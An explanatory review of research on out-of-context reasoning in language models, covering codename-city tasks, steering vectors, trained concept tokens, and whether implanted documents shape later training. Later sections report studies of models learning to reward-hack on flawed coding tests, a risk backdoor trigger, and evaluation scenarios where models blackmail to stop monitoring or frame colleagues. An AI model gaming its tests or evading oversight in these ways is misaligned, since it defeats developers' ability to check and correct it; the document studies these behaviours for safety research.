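In the Locations task, the training data contains distances and compass directions between a codenamed city and known ones. For example, City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. City 50337 is Paris, but the data never includes that fact. Treutlein and colleagues used five hidden cities and compared each only with cities at least 2,000 km away, so that a nearby city could not reveal the answer. They also added noise to the distances to prevent exact matches with figures memorized in pretraining.

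When asked which city a codename stood for, GPT-3.5 gave the right name 56% of the time, averaged over ten finetuned models. It also assigned 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighboring countries. The researchers checked for prior guesses by scoring the same answers under randomly chosen codenames. A model that ignored the codename but always named one of the five cities would score about 20% on the city question.

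In the Functions task, which works similarly, each of 19 simple functions has a random six-letter name, and the model learns to predict a function's output for a given input. After training, GPT-3.5 could often write the definition of a function such as x + 14, but had trouble with more complex ones. It could also work backwards from an output to an input, which it had never done in training.

No sentence in these datasets states the answer, so the model can't be reciting one. It could in principle recall many separate distances at test time and work out the city from them. Treutlein and colleagues think the model probably learns the city's identity during finetuning instead, because GPT-3.5 essentially failed at Locations when they put up to 200 of the observations in the prompt instead of finetuning on them. The comparison is suggestive but uneven, because finetuning used 5,045 observations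 for each city. But going from 10 to 200 observations in the prompt brought little or no improvement, so the smaller number may not explain the failure.

### Finetuning that acts like one fixed vector

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) investigated what this kind of finetuning changes inside Gemma 3 12B. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. They then asked whether a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations, could replace the correction. Besides Locations and Functions, they used two tasks about risk from earlier work by Betley and colleagues.

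| Task | Training examples | Test | Result with a trained steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe behavior | Choices that are always risky, or always safe | Does the model describe itself as risky or safe? | As good as LoRA or better |
| Locations | Distances and directions from a codenamed city | Can the model identify the city and answer questions about it? | As good as LoRA or better |
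| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a codenamed function | Can the model describe the function? | As good as LoRA or better |
| Risk backdoor | Risky choices when the prompt contains a trigger, safe ones otherwise | Does the model report that it has such a trigger? | Worse than the original model, as with LoRA |

Wang and colleagues first found that, for risky and safe behavior, a correction at layer 22 alone worked as well as corrections at every layer. They then measured what the single-layer correction added to the activations at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage. For the three tasks without a trigger, the cosine similarity between any two of these additions almost always had an absolute value close to 1, meaning that they pointed in nearly the same or opposite directions. The correction had rank 64, so it could have used as many as 64 independent directions.

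The additions therefore lay along a single line, but they could still have been larger for some tokens than for others, or pointed in opposite directions. The absolute value of cosine similarity doesn't depend on length or sign.

To test whether the shared direction was enough, Wang and colleagues extracted it from the finetuned model, scaled it to a fixed length and added it to the original model. On a function task with f(x) = 3x + 2, the extracted vectors reproduced the effect in early layers, but less reliably than LoRA and with weaker generalization. The researchers also trained a vector from scratch, without LoRA, while keeping the rest of the model frozen. The vectors in the table were trained this way. For Locations and Functions, the researchers chose to add the fixed vector only at the tokens of the codename.

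The extracted vectors for safe behavior also had a recognizable meaning. Wang and colleagues found that the ten tokens most similar to one such vector included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in Chinese, Japanese and Russian, along with "clarinet". The related words in several languages suggest that finetuning had produced something more general than an English word. But for Tokyo, the top tokens were fragments such as "teger" and "URI", with no apparent connection to the city.

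Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents the relevant concept and that finetuning moves the activations towards it. The model then uses the concept, through existing circuits, for other tasks such as describing itself or naming a local food. This would explain how a model could generalize so far from such narrow training.

The learned vectors don't fit the simplest version of this account, in which the vector for London, codenamed City 12345, would resemble the difference between the model's activations for "London" and for the codename. Adding that difference worked in early layers, but for functions the learned vectors had very low cosine similarity with the corresponding differences. Training runs with different random seeds also produced dissimilar vectors for the same function, so finetuning doesn't find a unique vector for a concept. Perhaps many vectors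 lead to the same representation a few layers later, which a researcher could check by comparing the activations there.

The explanation is also limited to a restricted kind of finetuning, LoRA at a single layer. On Locations and Functions, this worked at some layers, while LoRA at every layer had almost no success on the test questions. A single vector may explain the cases that generalize well because such a small change leaves less room for overfitting. Larger updates may work differently when they succeed.

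The backdoor task failed its test under both methods, so it can't show whether a vector is enough to make a model report its own trigger. But with a vector that the researchers always added at the last token, the model did learn the behavior, making risky choices almost only when the trigger was present, even on examples left out of training.

A fixed vector can have this effect through attention, which lets a token draw information from earlier tokens. The network compares each token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and the closer the match, the more it copies from that token. If the vector changes the last token's query so that it matches the trigger's key, the network copies information from the trigger when there is one. When Wang and colleagues restored the original queries at every layer, the trigger stopped working. A steering vector can therefore produce behavior that depends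 on context, so finding one doesn't mean that the model has shifted in general.

### From observations to descriptions

None of the four tasks trained the model on descriptions, so the result might extend to Pangolin, but that is an inference. Training that makes risky choices more likely directly changes behavior, and the test measures whether the model's description of itself changes too. Declarative training uses sentences about a behavior, and the test measures whether the behavior follows. A vector that makes "answers in German" more likely after "Pangolin" reduces the training loss even if it never makes the model write German. GPT-3 tended to recall descriptions without acting on them, as one would expect if training had changed how the model talks about German without affecting its use of the language.

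If the result does extend to descriptions, it would change what a success means. Training on 300 sentences about Pangolin might make the name activate an existing concept of replying in German. The name in the weather prompt would then activate that concept, and the model would reply in German without retrieving the sentence "Pangolin answers in German" or inferring anything from it. Training would already have combined the sentences through small changes to the weights, all in the same direction.

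Such behavior could still be concept-mediated, because the definition requires the behavior to follow the meaning of the description but doesn't require the model to consult the description before replying. A link from a name to a concept would survive rewording, and it could be confined to Pangolin. Sensitivity to meaning is harder to achieve. If training on "Pangolin never answers in German" also made the name activate the concept of replying in German, the link would be an association with a concept, which is broader than an association with a word but still doesn't reflect the "never". Wang and colleagues' tasks can't distinguish these cases, because their training data contains no denials.

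### Training one embedding and freezing the rest

Researchers can also add a new token to the vocabulary and train only its embedding, keeping every other weight frozen. The model then cannot store a new link between existing words, and whatever it does with the new token must come from computations it could already perform. Freezing the other weights also rules out a general shift outside the token's own contexts, because the model's output on any text without the token is exactly the same as before.

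This doesn't fully rule out surface association. *Concept Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2026) cites earlier work showing that a frozen model can reproduce a long passage word for word from a single trained embedding. Presumably, an embedding can also simply make certain words more likely to follow the token.

Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, used the method to teach Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B relations between invented symbols. In one task, the model learned to answer yes to questions such as whether v₁ is smaller than v₂ and whether v₂ is smaller than v₃. They then tested the model on pairs it had not seen, such as v₁ and v₃. The following figures are from the preprint and may differ from the published paper.

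When trained only on these neighboring pairs, Llama judged 97–99% of the longer comparisons correctly. But it had learned to call any such statement true, so it scored 1% on questions with the order reversed. To fix this, Shaki and colleagues added false statements to the training data, which gave more informative results.

The table shows Llama's accuracy on unseen pairs after this change, by the number of steps between the two symbols. The longest distance is nine steps, which implies that there are ten symbols. The first symbol is the smaller one in any pair that includes it, and the last is always the larger. The bottom row shows the scores that a much simpler rule would get by using only these two facts and guessing when a pair contains neither the first nor the last symbol.

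| Steps between symbols | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (%) | 61 | 55 | 61 | 65 | 65 | 76 | 90 | 90 |
| Knowing only the first and last symbols (%) | 63 | 64 | 67 | 70 | 75 | 83 | 100 | 100 |

Accuracy rose with the distance between symbols. This is surprising if the model works through the chain one link at a time, because a longer chain offers more chances for error. Shaki and colleagues propose that the embeddings instead place the symbols in order, somewhat as the model represents numbers, so noise matters less when symbols are far apart. When they averaged the embeddings from ten training runs, the symbols formed a pattern resembling the one for ordinary numbers, but they could not see this pattern in any single run.

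The simpler rule produces nearly the same rise without ordering the eight symbols between the first and last. Llama's scores are never higher than the rule's, so the model could have produced this particular result without learning the whole order. Its accuracy on pairs that include neither the first nor the last symbol would show whether it had learned the rest.

Other results were mixed. On equality, Llama recognized 62–72% of reversed statements, but its accuracy on chains fell from 57% at two steps to 45% at four, below the 50% expected from guessing. Llama averaged 65% across all relations and Mistral 60%, against a baseline of 49%. The published version, *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that models mostly performed better than chance but did not reason consistently on every question. It also concludes that the core reasoning happens during training,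 not when the model answers, which agrees with what Treutlein and colleagues inferred about cities.

### An embedding learned from definitions

Sastre and Rosá came closer to Pangolin than Shaki and colleagues did, because they trained on descriptions rather than on answers to questions. They collected definitions of a concept, replaced the concept's name with a new token, and trained the token's embedding to help a frozen Llama 3.1 8B Instruct predict the text. They used many definitions, with the token in different places, so that the embedding could not simply memorize one passage.

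One of the concepts was recasting, a teaching technique in which the teacher repeats a learner's sentence in correct form without pointing out the mistake. If a pupil says "she like reading", the teacher might reply, "She likes reading. What kind of books does she enjoy?" Sastre and Rosá trained the token on eight definitions that used the word 64 times. They then had the model respond as a tutor to 306 answers based on the writing of Uruguayan schoolchildren, of which 215 contained mistakes.

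| Instruction to the model | Recasts a mistake | Corrects it explicitly | Recasts a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of correction | 23 | 24 | 8 |
| Use the new token's technique | 62 | 26 | 41 |
| Avoid the new token's technique | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Use "recasting" | 17 | 78 | 42 |
| Use "recasting", with all the definitions in the prompt | 94 | 6 | 82 |

The most informative comparison is between the new token and the word "recasting", because the prompts were otherwise the same. The model corrected most mistakes with either one, but it usually used recasts with the token and explicit corrections with the word. So training on the definitions gave the embedding something that the ordinary word did not activate, and the model acted on it without training on examples of the task. The rise from 23% to 62% is weaker evidence, because the prompt without the token also lacked the instruction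 to correct mistakes.

Negating the token, which told the model to avoid recasting, reduced recasts by only 3 points but explicit corrections by 16. Sastre and Rosá interpret the results as a directional effect, in which asserting the token encourages the behavior and negating it discourages it. But a model that had learned precisely what recasting is should have switched to explicit corrections. In this prompt, the token seems to have meant something closer to correction in general.

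They also trained a token on 20 paragraphs about hallucinations, a language model's plausible but false answers. On 1,000 trivia questions, the model gave false answers 21.9% of the time when told not to generate what the token stood for, and 31.2% when told to generate it. The two prompts differed only in the words "Do not", so the model must have combined the negation with the token. But the rate was 28.7% with neither instruction, so asking for hallucinations increased them by only 2.5 points, which could be chance in a sample of this size. Both instructions made correct answers rarer and refusals to answer more common. A token trained on definitions of something unrelated would have shown how much of this any unfamiliar token causes.

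The method failed more clearly at storing new facts. Sastre and Rosá trained one token on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another on a 35-page invented article about the Austral Tower in Montevideo. With the first token, the model answered factual questions accurately. With the second, it identified the subject as a famous tower associated with Montevideo, but often made up names, dates and heights that contradicted the article. This suggests that an embedding can more easily select a concept the model already has than hold new details.

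Replying in German is a familiar concept, so Pangolin should be closer to the Eiffel Tower than to the Austral Tower. In another proposed test, a researcher would train one new token on "⟨token⟩ answers in German" and its rewordings, and another on the same number of statements that the chatbot never answers in German. If the frozen model then replied in German only under the first token, word association would be a much less likely explanation. Success would show that the model's existing computations can turn a description into behavior, but ordinary finetuning can change many more weights and might produce the behavior differently.

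### Pathways that a model does not normally use

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) considered experiments that copy only the part of an activation along a chosen direction from one prompt to another. A change in the model's output does not establish that the model uses that direction to represent the concept, because the copying may have activated a dormant pathway, one that can affect the output but plays no part when the model processes the prompts normally.

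For example, suppose a model has two internal signals. Signal A is 1 when the prompt concerns a German-speaking chatbot and 0 otherwise, but no later part of the network uses it. Signal B would trigger a German reply if it rose, but it stays at 0 for every ordinary prompt. A researcher picks a direction that combines A and B equally. Copying the activation along this direction from a prompt about Pangolin to a prompt about Aardvark sets both signals to 0.5. Signal B now triggers a German reply, although it did not cause Pangolin's German replies. Makelov and colleagues found examples of this in real models, including on a factual recall task.

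Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations could meet it. Neural networks often spread one concept over several components, so a useful direction may well include parts that look disconnected or dormant on their own. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions.

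Given the reply, it is unreasonable to dismiss a direction just because it can be split into such parts, but researchers still need to check whether an intervention produces activations that the model would otherwise have. The objection applies less to the mediation test proposed for Pangolin because that test copies the whole activation. In the example, this would set A to 1 and leave B at 0, and Aardvark would keep replying in English. The drawback is that a whole activation contains much besides the claim about German.

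The objection applies differently to Wang and colleagues' vectors. The extracted vectors come from changes that finetuning made, so the finetuned model does use them. It is unclear whether they reach the concept through the pathway the model uses when it processes an ordinary word such as "London", since the learned vectors have low similarity to differences in ordinary activations. The objection applies more strongly to a vector trained from scratch, because the training rewards any pathway that gives the right output, including one that neither the original nor the finetuned model uses.

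## Whether the learned claim shapes later training

Changing a model's activations tests whether a representation affects the next reply. A learned claim might also affect what the model learns later. Suppose a model has read that Pangolin answers in German and recommends tea over coffee. If researchers then train it to answer weather questions in German, without mentioning Pangolin, it might also start recommending tea. In this later-training design, researchers implant a claim, train the model on something related to it, and measure a behavior that the later training did not teach.

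Either stage could change that behavior by itself, so researchers have to compare four models. Suppose the original model recommends tea in 10% of its replies. After the documents alone it does so in 15%, after the German replies alone in 12%, and after both in 70%. Then

effect on later learning = (70 − 15) − (12 − 10) = 53 percentage points

The test question about drinks contains neither "Pangolin" nor any German, so its words can't directly prompt the model to recall the description. Experiment 3 by Berglund and colleagues also had a later training stage, but that stage rewarded the model for using German, the behavior in the description. The experiment therefore showed that a description can help a model find a rewarded behavior, but it did not show that the description changes what else the model learns.

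### Documents that excuse cheating

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, applied this design to a safety problem. Models that learn to exploit flawed tests during reinforcement learning can start to misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Developers can reduce it by inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. Jose and Stastny asked whether training the model on documents beforehand could also reduce emergent misalignment.

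*Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs* gives one argument for expecting a learned claim to shape later training. It supposes that pretraining gives a model expectations about which character it is playing, such as a good AI, an evil AI, or a good AI that exploits its rewards. To use invented numbers, suppose the model gives the evil AI a probability of 5% and the reward-exploiting good AI 1%, and both would cheat equally often. Training on cheating then favors the evil AI by 5 to 1. If documents had first raised the reward-exploiting good AI to 20% and left the evil AI at 5%, the same training would favor the good AI by 4 to 1.

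Jose and Stastny generated about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, about a fictional history in which researchers came to see reward hacking as a way for AI systems to help developers find flaws. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on these documents and an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. The trained model endorsed this view much more than the original Llama did on direct, indirect and adversarial tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. It also judged examples of cheating more favorably, whether the researchers presented them as its own work or another model's.

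The reinforcement learning used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. A model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into its code, and the system prompt described both tricks. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time. To measure misalignment, Jose and Stastny averaged ten scores between 0 and 1. Eight were ratings of conversations with an automated auditor. The other two came from scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague to expand its role.

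Training on the documents did not protect the model. The four runs that started from the document-trained model scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five that started from the original Llama scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The document-trained models were worse on all ten measures. When the researchers instead put the excuse in the prompt during training, Llama learned to cheat but scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

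An exact permutation test on the two sets of runs gives p = 0.008. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and the observed division is the most extreme, so p is 1/126, the smallest value possible with so few runs. The test therefore shows that the two sets of scores don't overlap, but it gives little information about how large the difference is.

Part of the gap also existed before the reinforcement learning. Training on the documents alone raised the blackmail score from about 0 to about 0.9, which adds about 0.09 to an average of ten measures. Jose and Stastny are unsure why the score rose, and note that others have criticized the blackmail scenario as unrealistic. An average without the blackmail score shows more fairly what the model learned from cheating.

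| Model (average of nine measures) | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to cheat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | +0.033 |
| Llama trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | +0.134 |

Training on the documents still made the later change about four times as large (p = 0.016 for the difference in final scores). The document-trained model reached only 0.334 after reinforcement learning with the flaws patched, so most of its increase came from learning to cheat rather than from further training in general.

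The document-trained model also started cheating earlier, which might have given it more practice. Jose and Stastny think this is unlikely to explain the result. Their training method compares several attempts at the same problem. Once all of the attempts cheat successfully, the model learns almost nothing from the comparison, and misalignment stayed flat after that point.

### Documents that add a link

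After this failure, the researchers ran a positive control to test whether documents can influence later learning at all. They wrote roughly 19,000 documents (59 million tokens) claiming that AI systems that exploit loopholes also tend to be consequentialists, judging actions by their outcomes. They trained Llama on these documents, then put it through the same reinforcement learning and asked it a broad set of ethical questions. The model appealed to consequences substantially more often when justifying its answers. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had much effect alone.

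Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can form a new association that guides later training, but do not easily override an old one. The original Llama had no strong link between cheating and consequentialism, but presumably had one between cheating and misalignment, since that link would explain why emergent misalignment happens.

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that documents can form new links between traits. They invented three characters with two traits each, wrote 1,000 documents about each character, and mixed the documents with web text. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the traits. After training on both the documents and the questions and answers, the other trait appeared in 23–93% of the models' responses. It never appeared after training on either alone.

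Hahm and colleagues also trained Qwen on a similar trait that the documents hadn't described, and on the two described traits in reverse order. In a further experiment, they added documents that linked the second trait to a third. No document described the first and third traits together.

| Character and its two traits | Second trait after training on a similar trait | First trait after training on the second | Third trait after training on the first |
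|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl: prefers owls; prefers acacia trees | 0% (cats), 9% (eagles) | 100% | 100% (favorite city is Gumi) |
| Quanquer: interested in quantum mechanics; wants to conquer humanity | 0% (AI), 10% (chemistry) | 97% | 71% (wants a vast structure built around Polaris) |
| Ducky: explains science like a rubber duck; discourages human friendships | 4% (Mickey Mouse), 0% (teacher) | 0% | 64% (recommends whisky as a gift for classmates) |

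The low rates in the second column are evidence against a general shift. If there had been one, any further training would have brought out the second trait. The result is less striking for Acaciawl than for the others, because the model may have read about the selectivity it later showed. The instructions for generating Acaciawl's documents, unlike those for Quanquer and Ducky, included the rule that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree.

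Ducky's traits were linked in only one direction. Hahm and colleagues suggest that the training replies about friendship, which weren't written in a duck's voice, may have taught the model not to use one. Later training also wasn't needed to bring out the second trait. Prompting the document-trained Qwen to show the first trait brought out the second in 45–56% of responses, compared with 0% for the original model.

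The model could produce these results without using what the documents claimed. Training on a character who likes owls and acacias could simply link the two preferences, so that strengthening one strengthens the other. The third traits fit a chain of such links particularly well, with owls linked to acacias and acacias to Gumi. Reversing the claim in the documents would make the test more informative. If documents stating that cheating systems almost never reason from consequences also made Llama more consequentialist after it learned to cheat, it would have learned only that the two topics go together.

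Hu and colleagues came closer to this comparison, because their documents describing Claude as a reward hacker and those denying it used related keywords about equally often. In another experiment, they trained models on documents and then on helpful replies, after which the models rarely sought reward. They then used a toy form of reinforcement learning that encouraged reward hacking. All the models hacked more, but those trained on documents describing Claude as a reward hacker sought reward substantially more than the others. This suggests that the documents' claims affected later learning, although the documents describing Claude as a reward hacker also included extra facts connecting reward-seeking thoughts to hacking.

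### Why the excuse may have failed

Jose and Stastny's title suggests that the model's belief was shallow, meaning that the model could state and defend the claim without being guided by it in later learning. Some of their belief tests may have measured something narrower than approval of cheating. In published sample questions, the researchers ask whether a standards body has issued a rule on testing AI specifications, or which certifications an engineer moving into AI safety should get. A model could learn the fictional history behind these questions without concluding that cheating is good. This explanation is incomplete, though, because the model also approved of actual cheating more than the original Llama did.

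The document-trained model became more misaligned than the original Llama. If an older association had merely survived the document training, the two models should have become about equally misaligned. A strong older association is also plausible, because pretraining uses hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens and these documents had 200 million. But learning to cheat raised the original Llama's score on the nine measures in the table by only 0.033, so the documents had little old effect to overcome.

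A side effect of the documents explains the direction better. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link they were meant to break. One sample document describes a framework that treats reward hacking "not as a symptom of misalignment" but as useful information. A model that learned mainly which ideas occur together would link reward hacking and misalignment more strongly after training on this sentence.

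Association could therefore explain both experiments without distinguishing new links from old ones. If so, both sets of documents strengthened the model's connection between two topics. The researchers wanted that effect from the documents about consequentialism, but the documents excusing cheating backfired because they were meant to separate the topics. Association is a weaker explanation for why the model spoke well of cheating, although the model may have been repeating praise from the documents. To test this explanation, researchers could train another copy of the model on documents that condemn reward hacking in matched vocabulary, then repeat the reinforcement learning. If both copies became similarly misaligned, that would suggest that the topic mattered more than the claim.

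The documents may also have excused a different kind of behavior from the one the model learned. The sample document praises AI systems that find loopholes and tell their developers, and contrasts them with systems that exploit loopholes silently. The reinforcement learning rewarded the model for passing the tests, not for reporting their flaws. A model that understood the document well might reasonably class its own cheating as silent exploitation, in which case the misalignment would not show that it had learned the claim only shallowly. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that documents about the specific tricks in their environment might have worked better.

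The comparison with inoculation prompting is not quite even either. One of the prompts explicitly described reward hacking as "helpful, aligned behavior in this case", which leaves much less room for interpretation. If a prompt is used only in training, the model could also learn to misbehave when it sees that prompt and behave normally without it. Documents can't create this separation, because their effect on the weights is present in both training and testing. The prompt's success therefore doesn't establish that a deeper belief with the same content would have worked.

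Jose and Stastny tested one model in one environment and trained it only with LoRA. They think that training all the weights or using more or better-designed documents could change the outcome. Diluting the documents to 10% or 1% of the training text did not remove the misalignment that appeared before reinforcement learning. The narrow setup mainly leaves open how general the failure is, but even one case shows that a model can pass a demanding set of belief tests and still learn something from later training that the tests would not have predicted.

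### Longer training and realistic situations

Developers would also want an implanted claim to survive largely unrelated training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text that included about 1% documents about AI systems that behave well, or badly, when the stakes are high. The models then chose between a good and a bad action in short scenarios.

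| Training documents | Bad choices, scenarios covered by documents | Bad choices, scenarios not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | 45% | 40% |
| AI systems behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| AI systems behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behavior kept much of their effect after Tice and colleagues trained the models on example conversations and preferences between replies. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about good behavior chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But after this stage, the model trained on documents about bad behavior also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues also report that documents about good behavior did not reduce emergent misalignment, though these documents did not offer an excuse for cheating.

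In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. Korbak, Raymond and colleagues used them in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant. They trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about good behavior and another on 230,000 about bad behavior, while a third copy skipped this stage. Each set contained about 340 million tokens. All three copies then received finetuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, but no safety training, since that might have hidden a difference between them.

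On the multiple-choice scenarios from the earlier study, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller, and smaller still on scenarios that the documents had not covered. According to the post's more pessimistic introduction, the effects of the documents about bad behavior tend to disappear after reasoning training.

The same order did not appear in more realistic settings. OpenAI used seven chat evaluations, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations that tend to elicit deception. The two document-trained models scored about the same on five. The model trained on documents about good behavior did better on a blackmail scenario, and the one trained on documents about bad behavior did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. On tasks where the models could take actions, such as secretly breaking rules or cheating on impossible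 coding problems, the three averages did not differ significantly.

The chat results are the most useful for judging whether the documents' meaning mattered. With either kind of document, the model was at least as well aligned as the copy trained without them, so opposite claims about the same subject had a similar effect, much as opposite sports preferences did in Terry's experiment. Korbak and colleagues suggest that the documents made alignment more salient to the model, whatever the AI systems in them did.

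This experiment mainly tests whether a claim survives later training, because that training used mathematics and coding problems, which have little bearing on how an AI system should behave. It had only one training run for each kind of document. Korbak and colleagues caution that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that adding documents earlier in pretraining might work better.

The effects of documents about Claude's reward hacking also persisted only in part. In Anthropic's Haiku model, reward hacking rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after training on documents that described it and fell to 2.9% after training on documents that denied it. Hu and colleagues found that almost no increase in deception or in attempts to overwrite a test remained after training closer to what Anthropic uses for its products. Some smaller effects on reward hacking and flattery remained. These were larger after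 reinforcement learning than after finetuning on example replies, probably because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own replies, which the learned claim can affect.
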